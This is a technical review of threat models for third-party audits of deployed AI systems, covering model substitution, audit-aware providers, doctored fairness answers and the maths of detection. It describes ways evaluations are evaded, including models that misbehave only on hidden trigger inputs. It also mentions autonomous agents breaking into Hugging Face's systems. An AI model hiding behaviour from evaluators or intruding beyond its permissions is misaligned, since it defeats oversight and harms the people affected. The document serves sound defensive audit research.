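# Threat modelling for third-party audits of deployed AI systems

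## External audits and the attackers they face

An external audit of an AI system is an examination by someone other than the organisation that offers it. The auditor tests the system, compares the results with what the provider has claimed, and reports to people who cannot run the tests themselves, such as customers, insurers and regulators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audits of the most capable systems should use deep, secure access to non-public information. They write that most outside assessments today lack this access and rely on public information and publicly accessible products. An auditor without this access sends questions to the system and reads its answers.

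In a third-party audit of a deployed AI system, the provider supplies the answers that the auditor examines. It usually also supplies the machine and one end of the connection, and it can change the system after the auditor leaves. The audit therefore needs a threat model. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for designers of Internet protocols, defines a threat model as a statement of the information, computing power and control of the system that a designer assumes an attacker has. A dedicated attacker with enough resources can break nearly anything, so a threat model identifies the threats worth worrying about and explicitly puts others out of scope.

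Suppose a regulator wants to check an assistant that advises customers whether to apply for a loan, based on their descriptions of their finances. The provider has stated which language model produces the advice. The regulator writes 500 questions about invented borrowers, 250 women and 250 men, and sends them through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the assistant. The provider runs the machines itself and has a cheaper model that it could serve instead of the one it named, saving a little money on each answer.

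### The steps of an audit and what needs protecting

The audit starts from a claim, here that a particular model gives the advice. The asset at this step is the model's identity, which can be defined more or less strictly. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) treats two models as the same if they belong to one family and have the same size. *IMMACULATE* (2026) is stricter and counts it as a violation if a server runs the right model at a lower numerical precision than advertised, which reduces the computation needed for each answer. The choice of definition affects how common cheating appears. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the developer's reference version. *Forty Questions*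 (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, matched 92 of 96 services to the model they claimed. Both findings can be true, because a compressed Llama is still recognisably Llama and may fail only the stricter comparison. A claim that names only a model also leaves the rest of the product unspecified. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point out that systems such as ChatGPT combine several models with input and output filters, and that these parts change over time.

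The next asset to protect is the secrecy of the audit questions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, observe that auditors often take test data from public benchmarks or disclose it to the provider, and that nothing then requires the provider to finish its model before seeing the data. A provider that knows the questions can train a model that passes on them but does badly on others.

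A company can distort an audit without training a model, as a case from advertising shows. In 2025 Reuters reported, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025), on internal documents about Meta's Ad Library, a public database that regulators and researchers search for fraudulent advertisements. As Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta feared, and the company added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets. Meta denies that the removals were for show and, according to Communicate, describes them as genuine enforcement. They may have been, since the scams did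 disappear from the results, but the regulators' searches also stopped giving a fair sample of the advertisements that remained.

The questions then travel over a connection. Rescorla and Korver name three things to protect: confidentiality (nobody else reads the messages), integrity (nobody alters them) and authentication (the party at the other end is the intended one). Encryption can secure all three against outsiders, but only between the two ends of the encrypted link. The regulator's message may pass through several links. Bruckner describes a market of resellers, and of aggregators that route requests among dozens of upstream services. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, note that such third parties are typically endpoints of the encrypted connection and see much of the content unencrypted.

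The host, meaning the machine and whoever controls it, is at the far end of the range of attackers. The assets are the model, its instructions and any test software the auditor has installed. An administrator can normally read and change all of them. A trusted execution environment (a hardware area isolated from the rest of the machine) and attestation (a signed statement from the hardware of what software it loaded) can limit that power.

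Each answer has to meet two conditions that are easily confused. It should be the model's real output for the question the regulator sent, and it should be what a customer would have received. *Forty Questions* found that providers sometimes add text in front of an auditor's message, so the model answers a slightly different question. A provider can also hide a violation by altering a few outputs. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit of 400 yes-or-no answers, split evenly between two groups, in which the gap between the groups' rates of favourable answers is one percentage point larger than the rules allow. Changing two answers is enough to hide the excess, and with the regulator's 500 questions it would take three.

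It is hard for an outside auditor to tell when a developer has altered a model's answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response or its response to some other input. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive, and an auditor who can only use the API doesn't have it. The study used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not apply to a language model that gives written loan advice.

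Once auditors have their answers, they must report them and be able to prove what they report. Rescorla and Korver distinguish knowing who sent a message from being able to prove it to a third party. Security engineers call the second ability non-repudiation, and it is hard to achieve because one side wants to prove what the other wants to deny. The provider may also influence what the report contains. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to accept that OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

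The last step is the period in which others rely on the report, and it is the only step that matters to the loan customers. The asset is the report's continued validity. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire once those conditions fail. Reuel and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify that the version an auditor examined is the version now in use, and they add that systems may change more often than auditors examine them.

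*Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running audits inside protected hardware, sets out goals that largely match these assets. The auditor should be able to verify the model and the version of the test, and users should later be able to check that an audited model produced their answers. The model's weights and the audit data should stay confidential. The design also aims for transparency and statelessness. Transparency requires publishing digital fingerprints of the base software, the model and the audit, with build steps that others can verify. Statelessness means that the system should keep nothing from earlier prompts, because any residue could affect later answers or leak information.

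### Finding the attackers

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps of threat modelling in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. The analyst draws how data flows through a system and marks the entry points, the assets and the boundaries where someone gains more rights. The analyst then lists the threats, then the countermeasures, and finally checks for gaps. For the loan audit, the diagram is little more than a line from the regulator to the API, on to the machine and back. To identify the attackers, the analyst asks who is on that line or could reach it, what they hold, when they can act and why they would.

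The provider controls the model, the machine it runs on and the other end of the auditor's connection. It can act at any time, and it gains from passing the audit cheaply. An employee with full access to the same machine may also interfere with the audit for personal reasons. Ditz and colleagues mention bribery, coercion and disgruntlement, and in such cases both the provider and the regulator are victims.

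The loan provider owns its machines. If it rented them, a cloud company would hold them. That company would have made no claims about the model and might have no contract with the regulator.

A reseller already sits on the connection to the model. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told Microsoft's engineers to watch for third parties that build a façade over somebody else's model. They were concerned about harm to Microsoft and its customers, but the same façade lets a reseller sell one model under another's name. An outsider must first gain a position on the network or break into the machine. Unlike a reseller, an outsider such as a competitor might want the assistant to fail.

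An attacker's options depend on timing. Before the audit, an attacker can learn the questions and prepare the model for them. During the audit, they can alter, relay or redirect messages, and afterwards they can change what customers get. For example, an employee who leaves the company the week before the audit may have leaked the questions but cannot alter the model's answers during it.

Threat models for audits tend not to treat the auditor as a possible attacker. *IMMACULATE* assumes that the auditor always behaves honestly, while Luck and colleagues assume one who follows the rules but may be curious. Providers are more wary of auditors. Goyal and colleagues point out that even API access can allow someone to extract training data or train a rival model on the outputs, and companies resist giving auditors more access because they fear exposing trade secrets and personal data.

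### Motives, prevention and detection

How much protection an audit needs depends on the provider's motive, and providers can be roughly ranked by motive, starting with the careless one. A careless provider updates the model halfway through the 500 questions because an update was due, and doesn't think to tell the regulator. An unannounced change damages a study whether or not anyone intended it to. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm under study changed without notice.

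The next attacker after the careless provider is one that cheats for profit. *IMMACULATE* assumes a "rational and economically motivated" server that cuts its computing costs or inflates its bills, but never spends extra computation on deceiving anyone. The paper also assumes that a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10 per cent of requests and cannot tell the auditor's requests from those of ordinary users. These assumptions reasonably describe a reseller that skims a little money from millions of requests. They fit the loan audit badly, because the provider there may well know which account belongs to the regulator, and three altered answers in 500 are only 0.6 per cent, well below the 10 per cent the paper assumes.

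A more cautious provider cheats only where it expects to get away with it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) gave cryptography a formal model of this behaviour. Earlier work had mostly assumed either semi-honest parties, who follow the rules but try to learn from the messages they see, or malicious ones, who may do anything. Aumann and Lindell argued that many companies fit neither description because they are willing to cheat but cannot tolerate the embarrassment of being caught. Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy allows an attacker to cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties catch the attacker with probability at least ε × *p*.

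The most extreme attacker sets no limit on the harm it will do and accepts any consequence, including exposure. A saboteur may fit this description, but a lender's supplier usually doesn't because it has customers to lose.

Bruckner assumes a provider that wants to save on computation without being detected, and considers three levels of ability. An oblivious provider substitutes another model and ignores the content of incoming requests. A filtering provider recognises known test questions and routes them to the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to reproduce the genuine model's pattern of answers. Bruckner sets this last case aside, arguing that matching a model on arbitrary questions amounts to running it. That argument is persuasive for arbitrary questions, but a provider that had seen 500 questions beforehand could answer them from a stored list.

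Aumann and Lindell guarantee detection, and they stress that this does not stop anyone from cheating. Detection reveals an attack with some probability and after some delay, whereas prevention makes the attack fail. Sound encryption between regulator and provider, for example, prevents an eavesdropper from reading the questions, whatever the eavesdropper's motives.

Check questions can only detect altered answers. Suppose the regulator already knows the proper answers to 50 of its 500 questions, perhaps from earlier queries through an ordinary customer account, and the provider alters three answers without knowing which 50 those are. By the formula of Godinot and colleagues, the chance that at least one check question reveals the change is 1 − (1 − 3/500)<sup>50</sup>, or about 26 per cent.

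A 26 per cent chance of detection will deter a provider that weighs gain against loss if exposure would cost it more than about four times what the deception earns, but it will not deter a saboteur. A careless provider does not make this calculation, but it also hides nothing, so simple checks have a good chance of finding its mistakes. Delay also matters, because if the regulator repeats its test every three months, customers may take advice from the wrong model for most of that time before anyone notices.

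### Four classes of attack

Rescorla and Korver recommend sorting attacks by the capabilities they require. For audits, this gives three classes. In a guessing-based attack, the attacker can only reply, and so submits answers in the hope that they pass. In an interception attack, the attacker has a place on the connection and can read, relay, replay or alter messages. In a host-level attack, the attacker controls the machine and can read or change the model, the audit software or the stored results.

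The class depends on what the attack requires, regardless of what else the attacker owns. A provider that lets its cheaper model answer all 500 questions, and trusts that the advice will look right, is guessing, even though it owns the machine. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes a similar case, which it calls spoofing, where a provider uses a substitute model to try to reproduce the signal that the auditor expects from the claimed model. Altering answers also counts as guessing, because the provider needs only an idea of what the regulator wants to see in order to change a "no" into a "yes".

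The regulator could also fail to detect the same cheaper model in other ways. In an interception attack, a reseller might recognise the regulator's account, relay its 500 questions to the claimed model and give everyone else the cheaper one. In a host-level attack, an employee with administrator's rights might let the cheaper model answer and then overwrite the results file. Secret questions make guessing harder but don't prevent anyone from overwriting the results file.

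Unlike these attacks, post-deployment tampering happens after the audit. The provider serves the claimed model throughout the audit, receives its certificate and moves its customers to the cheaper model the following month. All 500 audit answers are genuine, so the regulator's report is accurate when published, and better questions would not change it. The standard cryptographic remedy is a commitment, a published fingerprint that binds the provider to one model, but this helps customers only if someone checks later answers against it.

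Tampering is defined by when it happens, so it can combine with each of the other classes. An attacker who changes the system later still needs some means of doing so. The provider can use its own machine, and a reseller can use its place on the connection to add an instruction to each customer's message. If the regulator returns with new questions, the cheaper model's answers will be guesses. An analyst who classifies an attack as tampering therefore still has to establish what the attacker held.

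### Why the provider is an unusual adversary

Network security usually assumes that the attacker sits between two honest parties. Rescorla and Korver explicitly assume that the attacker controls nearly all of the channel but has not compromised the machines at either end, and they call protection against a compromised end "extraordinarily difficult". In an audit, the suspected attacker is the audited party, which is at one end of the channel. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the regulator's questions, but it still delivers them to the party with the most reason to misuse them.

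Designers noticed this gap long before anyone audited language models. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams a checklist of threats and named several dangers that software alone could not handle. One was the rogue administrator, against whom "there is very little we can do". Another was a vendor that abuses users' trust, for instance through code that sends users' data back to it without consent. A provider that owns its machines can be both administrator and vendor. In a now-expired draft, Arkko and Farrell proposed widening the Internet's threat model to cover endpoints that are malicious or whose interests differ from those of their users. The loan provider's interests can differ in this way without any malice.

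Most research on poisoned training data treats the provider as the defender and an outsider as the attacker, as Luck and colleagues point out. An audit reverses these roles, making the provider the potential attacker. Their example is an insurance company that decides claims with a model it wants to keep private. The auditor has to establish that the model is accurate without seeing inside it, while the company can set the model's parameters and training data however it likes. Asking the company to run a protective procedure provides no assurance by itself, since a dishonest company can ignore the request.

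The provider is also vulnerable, because it can lose its name, contracts, customers and usually a licence if it is caught. Detection therefore deters providers more than it deters most anonymous intruders. A regulator may also be able to set the terms of the test. Godinot and colleagues' scheme relies on this power, assuming that a regulator can require an audit protocol as long as it needs only a reasonable amount of computation.

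### The STRIDE checklist

Kohnfelder and Garg's checklist, STRIDE, is now a standard tool, and Microsoft still uses it in its threat-modelling software. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst asks how each could occur in the system. Ditz and colleagues applied STRIDE to the human supervisors of AI systems, and it works for the loan audit too.

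| Threat | In the loan audit | Attack class |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | The cheaper model answers under the name of the claimed one | Guessing-based; interception if a reseller relays the questions |
| Tampering: changing data without authority | Someone alters answers in transit, or rewrites the assistant's instructions after the certificate | Interception, host-level or post-deployment tampering |
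| Repudiation: denying an action afterwards | The provider denies having given a damaging answer | Any |
| Information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people | The questions reach the provider's developers before the test | Interception or host-level |
| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | The API cuts off the regulator's account after 300 questions | None of the four |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | An outsider obtains administrator's rights on the machine | Host-level |

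Denial of service falls outside the four classes because it deceives nobody about the system, and *Attestable Audits* puts it out of scope. Obstruction is fairly common in practice, though. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies had promised or were obliged to share data, but researchers repeatedly had to wait for it or never received it.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines tampering as unauthorised modification of data, but the provider has every right to modify its own model and may do so weekly, for good reasons. A later change becomes an attack only when the provider hides it from people who still rely on the report. Whether the change matters to them depends on whether the report certified a model, a set of instructions, or the assistant as customers use it.

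## Mathematical results on guessed and doctored answers

A provider may let a cheaper model answer the regulator's questions in the hope that the answers will pass. Suppose each question works as a challenge, and a false answer passes one challenge with probability *g*. If the challenges are fresh and independent, false answers pass all *k* of them with probability *g*<sup>*k*</sup>. For *g* = 0.5, the probability of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly, the chance of passing 20 challenges is about one in a million.

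A cheaper model will usually do much better than a coin flip. If it gives an acceptable answer 99 per cent of the time, it passes 100 challenges with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The auditor would need 1,375 challenges to reduce that probability to one in a million.

The genuine model also has to pass, but it can miss a challenge because language models choose their words partly at random. If it misses one challenge in a thousand, an honest provider fails a test that requires 100 perfect answers about 10 per cent of the time. The auditor can allow for this by forgiving one miss, but the close imitation then passes about 74 per cent of the time.

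### Reused, predictable and correlated challenges

The formula fails if the provider has seen the challenges before, because it can then answer from a stored list and *g* becomes 1. Even a 1 per cent chance that the 20 yes-or-no questions leaked raises the guesser's overall chance of passing to at least 1 per cent, about ten thousand times the figure from the formula. Adding more questions from the same file does not lower that 1 per cent minimum.

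Predictable challenges have the same weakness, since a provider can recognise a published test and send it to the genuine model. Bruckner tries to prevent this by drawing questions during the audit from an open-ended family of paraphrased everyday questions, so the provider has no fixed list to match them against.

Correlated challenges make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the regulator rewords one question 20 times, a model that answers one version acceptably will probably answer the others acceptably too. In the extreme case, the 20 challenges provide no more evidence than one, and the guesser passes half the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of substitution by services that route requests to models, gives a similar warning about long replies. Each word in a reply depends on the words before it, whereas separate API calls are independent, so the auditor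 should count calls rather than words. That independence is an assumption, because the provider could log the regulator's requests and make later replies depend on earlier ones.

### Replacing only some of the replies

A provider can lower its risk of detection by using the cheaper model for only some replies. Let *r* be the share of replies it replaces, and *d* the probability that the auditor notices a replaced reply. Each query then reveals the substitution with probability *rd*, and *n* independent queries reveal it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *rd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the provider replaces 5 per cent of replies and the auditor notices 30 per cent of those, *rd* is 0.015 and 199 queries give a 95 per cent chance of detection. The number of queries needed for that chance is roughly 3 divided by *rd*, so halving the share of replaced replies roughly doubles it.

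| Share of replies replaced (*r*), with *d* = 0.3 | Queries for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99 |
| 5% | 199 |
| 1% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 9,985 |

These figures do not account for false alarms. Suppose the auditor's test also flags 1 per cent of genuine replies. Over 199 queries to an honest provider, the test raises at least one alarm 86 per cent of the time, so a single alarm proves very little. The auditor has to count alarms and judge whether their rate fits an honest provider (1 per cent) or one that replaces a twentieth of its replies (about 2.5 per cent). Telling these apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction takes roughly 850 queries.

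The harm from false alarms depends on how well the test separates the two models. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, when the margin is wide, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/*r*, where *r* is the replaced share, so halving *r* doubles the number of queries. When the margin is narrow, the number grows in proportion to 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>, so halving *r* quadruples it.

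The share may also vary over time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider may divert requests to another model when the one the customer asked for is overloaded. An auditor who sends all 199 queries on a quiet night could then find nothing, even if customers get the other model every afternoon.

### Providers that recognise the auditor

In the detection formula, *r* is the share of the auditor's replies that the provider replaces, which may differ from the share for customers. An audit-aware provider, one that recognises the auditor's requests and treats them differently, can set *r* to zero while replacing any share of customers' replies. The auditor then receives only genuine replies, so the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − 0)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0, however many queries *n* it sends. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*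 (2025) aims to use prompts that a provider cannot distinguish from ordinary traffic.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a more general result that holds for any system that turns inputs into outputs. The proof concerns a model that behaves badly only on certain "trigger" inputs, which make up a share ε of what an evaluator tries and a larger share δ of what users send. After the evaluator tries *n* random inputs, any method of estimating the harm to users has a worst-case expected error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *L* is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

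The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers except on triggers. If each question independently has probability ε of hitting a trigger, all <em>n</em> questions miss with probability (1 − ε)<sup><em>n</em></sup>. In that case the evaluator gets the same answers from either model, so any estimate it makes must be far from the true value for at least one of them.

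For an audit-aware provider, the trigger is a request from a customer. Suppose the provider gives half of all customers a cheaper model whose advice is bad 20 percentage points more often. The overall rate of bad advice rises by 10 points, and the auditor cannot distinguish this from no rise. By Srivastava's conservative bound, the auditor's error is at least 2.5 points, however many questions the auditor asks.

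Srivastava shows that an auditor gains nothing by choosing each question in light of earlier answers if the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, because each new question has the same small chance of hitting one. But this result is weaker, since random scattering makes triggers just as rare for users. To make them rare for the auditor and common for users, the proof has to assume that the deployed system has a secret key that the auditor lacks. The loan provider doesn't need such a key if the regulator's account name arrives with every request.

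### Flexible models and manipulation-proof auditing

Most of the theory on doctored answers concerns fairness audits like the regulator's. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the rate of favourable answers in one group minus the rate in the other. If the assistant encourages 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women to apply, the gap is 10 percentage points. The provider passes if the gap is within the audit's tolerance.

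A provider can defeat such an audit without giving any false answers by tampering with its model after deployment. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, using the manipulation-proof auditing framework that Yan and Zhang introduced in 2022. Before the audit, the provider declares what kind of model it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. During the audit, it answers truthfully. Afterwards, it may switch to any other model of the declared kind that gives the same answers to the questions already asked. If the answers differed, the auditor could expose the switch by repeating the questions.

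The auditor therefore wants to know how far the gap could move among all the models that match the recorded answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the declared kind of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the largest possible difference is 2 minus the tested share of the first group minus the tested share of the second. Suppose there are 10,000 possible descriptions each of female and male borrowers, and the regulator asks about 250 of each. The largest difference is then 2 − 0.025 − 0.025 = 1.95. The gap can only run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the audit has ruled out almost nothing.

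The proof works because a fully flexible model's answers to some questions carry no information about its answers to the rest. Among the people the regulator didn't ask about, one replacement model could approve every man and refuse every woman, and another could do the opposite, yet both would match the audit record. The result depends only on the number of questions per group, so no strategy for choosing questions can beat random sampling. Godinot and colleagues call the theorem "No need to aim".

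No real model can produce every pattern, so an extended proof covers models that can fit any answers on a limited set of questions and still closely follow a chosen rule elsewhere. Many large models can do this. However, the rule used in the proof is to sort people by group, so the proof establishes how unfair a consistent replacement could be, but not that it would still perform its task well.

The evidence on accuracy comes from experiments by Godinot and colleagues on three tabular datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes, the largest covering 22,268 people. They tried 500 settings of four simple model types, from linear models to boosted decision trees. Within each type, they compared the most accurate setting with the one that left the most room for manipulation. The more manipulable setting was less than 1 per cent less accurate in all cases except decision trees and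 linear models on the small student dataset.

That figure is the accuracy lost by choosing a flexible kind of model, and the experiments did not measure the accuracy of an unfair replacement. On the two larger datasets, the settings that an honest provider would choose for accuracy left little room for manipulation, so the danger comes mainly from a provider that chooses its model with the audit in mind.

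The framework also depends on the provider's declaration of what kind of model it uses. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) argue that every such assumption makes an audit more efficient but gives the provider another way to manipulate it. They want auditors to rely only on disclosures they can reliably verify, for example through legal access to data on the provider's servers.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

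An auditor who has some idea of what good answers look like can check whether a model's answers are plausible as well as fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider that serves one model to its users and a doctored version to the auditor. The provider receives all the audit questions at once and recognises them, which is the worst case for the auditor. The auditor has a set of models that would be plausible for the task, and checks that the answers are fair and that they look like the answers of a plausible model.

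This method always fails if the provider knows which models the auditor considers plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that at least one plausible model is fair, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the provider without an audit. A provider that knows the plausible set can find such a model and give its answers, which pass both tests. A regulator who judged the loan assistant against a public dataset of past loan decisions would be vulnerable to this strategy.

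The provider's task is harder if the auditor has collected a private dataset with known correct answers. The auditor then treats a model as plausible if its errors on this dataset stay below a tolerance. Because the provider cannot see the dataset, its best approach is to change as few of its real answers as it needs to make them fair. The auditor catches the provider if these changes push the errors above the tolerance.

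Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use geometry to calculate the chance that the auditor notices doctored answers. They represent the plausible models as a ball around the auditor's correct answers, with the tolerance as its radius, and the fair models as a flat surface that cuts through the ball. Doctoring moves the provider's model to the nearest point on the surface, and the auditor notices if that point lies outside the ball. They assume that the honest model is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball and never outside it, which rules out false accusations by definition.

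If the correct answers are perfectly fair, the surface passes through the centre of the ball, every doctored model stays inside, and the chance of detection is zero. If the surface only touches the edge of the ball, nearly every doctored model lands outside and the chance of detection is 1. This second result has limited use because almost no plausible model is then fair, so the auditor could have predicted an unfair model without asking any questions.

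In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues doctored the answers by applying standard techniques for making models fairer to the audit answers only. Raising the number of audit questions from 100 to 5,000 reduced the unfairness a provider could hide to zero in only one of the four cases they show, in which the model judged whether a person was smiling. The auditor could set a tight tolerance in that case because good models give similar answers about smiles. For a question such as who should apply for a loan, on which competent advisers disagree, a regulator would have to accept a wide range of answers, and a dishonest provider could use that range to hide unfairness.

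### A second source of answers

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with a single audit interface and no outside knowledge cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. They assume that the provider knows the questions and the measure. If some set of answers would pass, the provider can return it, and a fair model might have given the same answers. If no set of answers would pass, every provider fails, honest or not, and the test is worthless. The auditor therefore learns only whether the interface complies, and nothing about the product behind it.

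The remedy is to check the provider's answers against a second source that the provider does not control or cannot adapt to the auditor. The simplest such source is the public product. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recount that, during the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for researchers and what the public saw. The loan regulator could similarly submit some of its questions through ordinary customer accounts. If the two sources should match exactly, a single mismatch shows that the provider doctored its answers.

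The provider's answers to the auditor and the data on its public site usually don't match exactly, even when the provider is honest. The site might not record a borrower's gender, for example, so the auditor has to infer it from a first name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allow for this by estimating how often the matching method is right and testing whether there are more mismatches than its errors can explain. In their simulation, a method based on French first names was right 94.2 per cent of the time, so an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons.

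The simulated provider used an income model that gave women favourable results at 24 per cent of the rate for men. To pass the 80 per cent threshold, the provider had to change about 32 per cent of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that 127 comparisons, out of 750 queries in total, had a 70 per cent chance of detecting this. This is more cautious than the higher probability their own detection formula gives for the same inputs.

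The auditor must not rely on the provider to estimate how reliable the matching is. Under the same formula, a provider that doctored its answers at this rate would produce about 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons. If the provider had persuaded the auditor that matching fails for a third of all records, the auditor would consider 43 mismatches normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider with this influence can always hide its doctoring among the expected errors, however many comparisons the auditor makes. They recommend calibrating the method with external sources such as a national census.

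The scheme also fails if the provider recognises the auditor's customer accounts, because both sources then show doctored answers. A second source therefore helps only as far as the auditor can pass for a customer when using it.

### Hiding the questions among others

In an oblivious audit, the provider knows that an audit is happening, but not which of its answers the auditor will read. In Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper on the method, the provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and gives the auditor a commitment to its answers. The auditor then draws a random sample and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. Retrieval took about a millisecond per query for a 128-kibibyte database and 3.6 seconds for an 8-gibibyte one.

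Hiding the questions does not by itself reveal any doctoring. The auditor also needs some check questions with known answers, like the regulator's 50. These "canaries" serve as a small second source. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detecting manipulation as

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of questions the provider answers and *m* the number of answers it changes, so *m*/*n* is the fraction it falsifies. The auditor has *k* canaries, and *q* is the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from the other questions. If the provider recognises every canary, *q* and the chance of detection are both 0. The regulator's 26 per cent chance of noticing three altered answers in 500 came from this formula with *q* = 1 and 50 canaries.

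In an ordinary audit, the provider can see the questions and needs to change only enough answers to bring the gap on those questions within the tolerance. In an oblivious audit, it has to change answers throughout the candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample may be larger than the gap in the whole set. Godinot and colleagues derive a margin large enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, using a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average.

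One case uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute. The model's gap is 16.4 points, and the provider wants to hide half of it. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 questions, the provider must change 39 answers. With 50 canaries and *q* = 0.8, the auditor detects the changes with probability 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 39/1,389)<sup>50</sup>, or 67.9 per cent. In the oblivious audit, the provider answers 2,778 questions and changes 156 of the answers, and the probability of detection rises to 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 156/2,778)<sup>50</sup>, or 90.0 per cent.

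The larger set does not produce this gain on its own, because hiding half the gap across 2,778 questions would take 78 changes, which is the same fraction as before and gives the same 68 per cent chance of detection. The figure of 156 assumes that the provider removes the whole gap, because the theorem's margin is larger than the tolerance in this case. But the theorem gives a sufficient condition for passing, so a provider may pass with fewer changes. A normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider an 80 per cent chance of passing and the auditor about a 75 per cent chance of detecting the doctoring. That chance of detection is still higher than in an ordinary audit, but much lower than the headline comparison suggests.

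The method is weakest when one group is small, because each changed answer then moves that group's rate further. In a dataset of hateful posts where the smaller language group made up 8 per cent of the candidates, using 50 canaries raised the chance of detection only from 1.5 per cent in an ordinary audit to 2.8 per cent. Godinot and colleagues also point out that the provider knows the whole candidate set, so it can answer those questions fairly and all others unfairly. Passing the audit may therefore mean little if the set does not resemble what customers ask.

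### From small classifiers to language models

Several of these results hold for models of any size or type. An audit-aware provider that sends the auditor only genuine replies defeats an audit with any number of queries. The proofs about public prior knowledge and a single interface assume only that the provider can choose its answers. A provider of a language model can do this without training anything, by placing a list of 500 prepared replies in front of the model.

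The theorem on flexible models applies less neatly to language models. It relies on a model giving the same answer whenever the auditor repeats a question, but a language model may word its reply differently each time. A different reply does not prove that the provider has changed the model, so the auditor would have to compare the distribution of many replies before and after. The number of possible prompts is also practically unlimited, so 500 questions cover a negligible share and the theorem's worst case becomes even worse. Experiments would be needed to show how far a real language model's fairness could shift while its replies to the audit questions stayed the same. The existing experiments used tables of at most 22,268 people and do not settle this, and there is no reason to expect their accuracy loss of below 1 per cent to hold for language models.

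How well an audit resists doctored answers also depends on what it measures. Demographic parity requires yes-or-no outcomes, so someone has to classify each page of loan advice as encouraging or not. Some classifications will be wrong, and a provider could get several discouraging paragraphs classified as encouraging by adding a favourable final sentence. Godinot and colleagues expect the oblivious audit to work for other measures if the auditor can calculate how much one changed answer affects the result. The method suits averages over many customers, but it is poorly suited to a safety test that a single dangerous reply is enough to fail, because the provider then has to doctor only that reply.

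Written replies have the advantage of giving the auditor far more information than a yes or no. Goyal and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they rank a random dishonest reply as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Their detectors of altered classifier outputs scored about 0.50 when given only the yes or no, regardless of how much data or computation they had. In a separate test on four language models, detectors that used only the text of a reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91 at detecting lies, depending on the model.

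That test covered lies told by the model, and a provider that swaps or edits replies may leave different traces. The detectors also performed poorly on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access to the models' inner layers and the most training data, they averaged 0.67 on those lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on.

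## Experiments on recognising a substituted model

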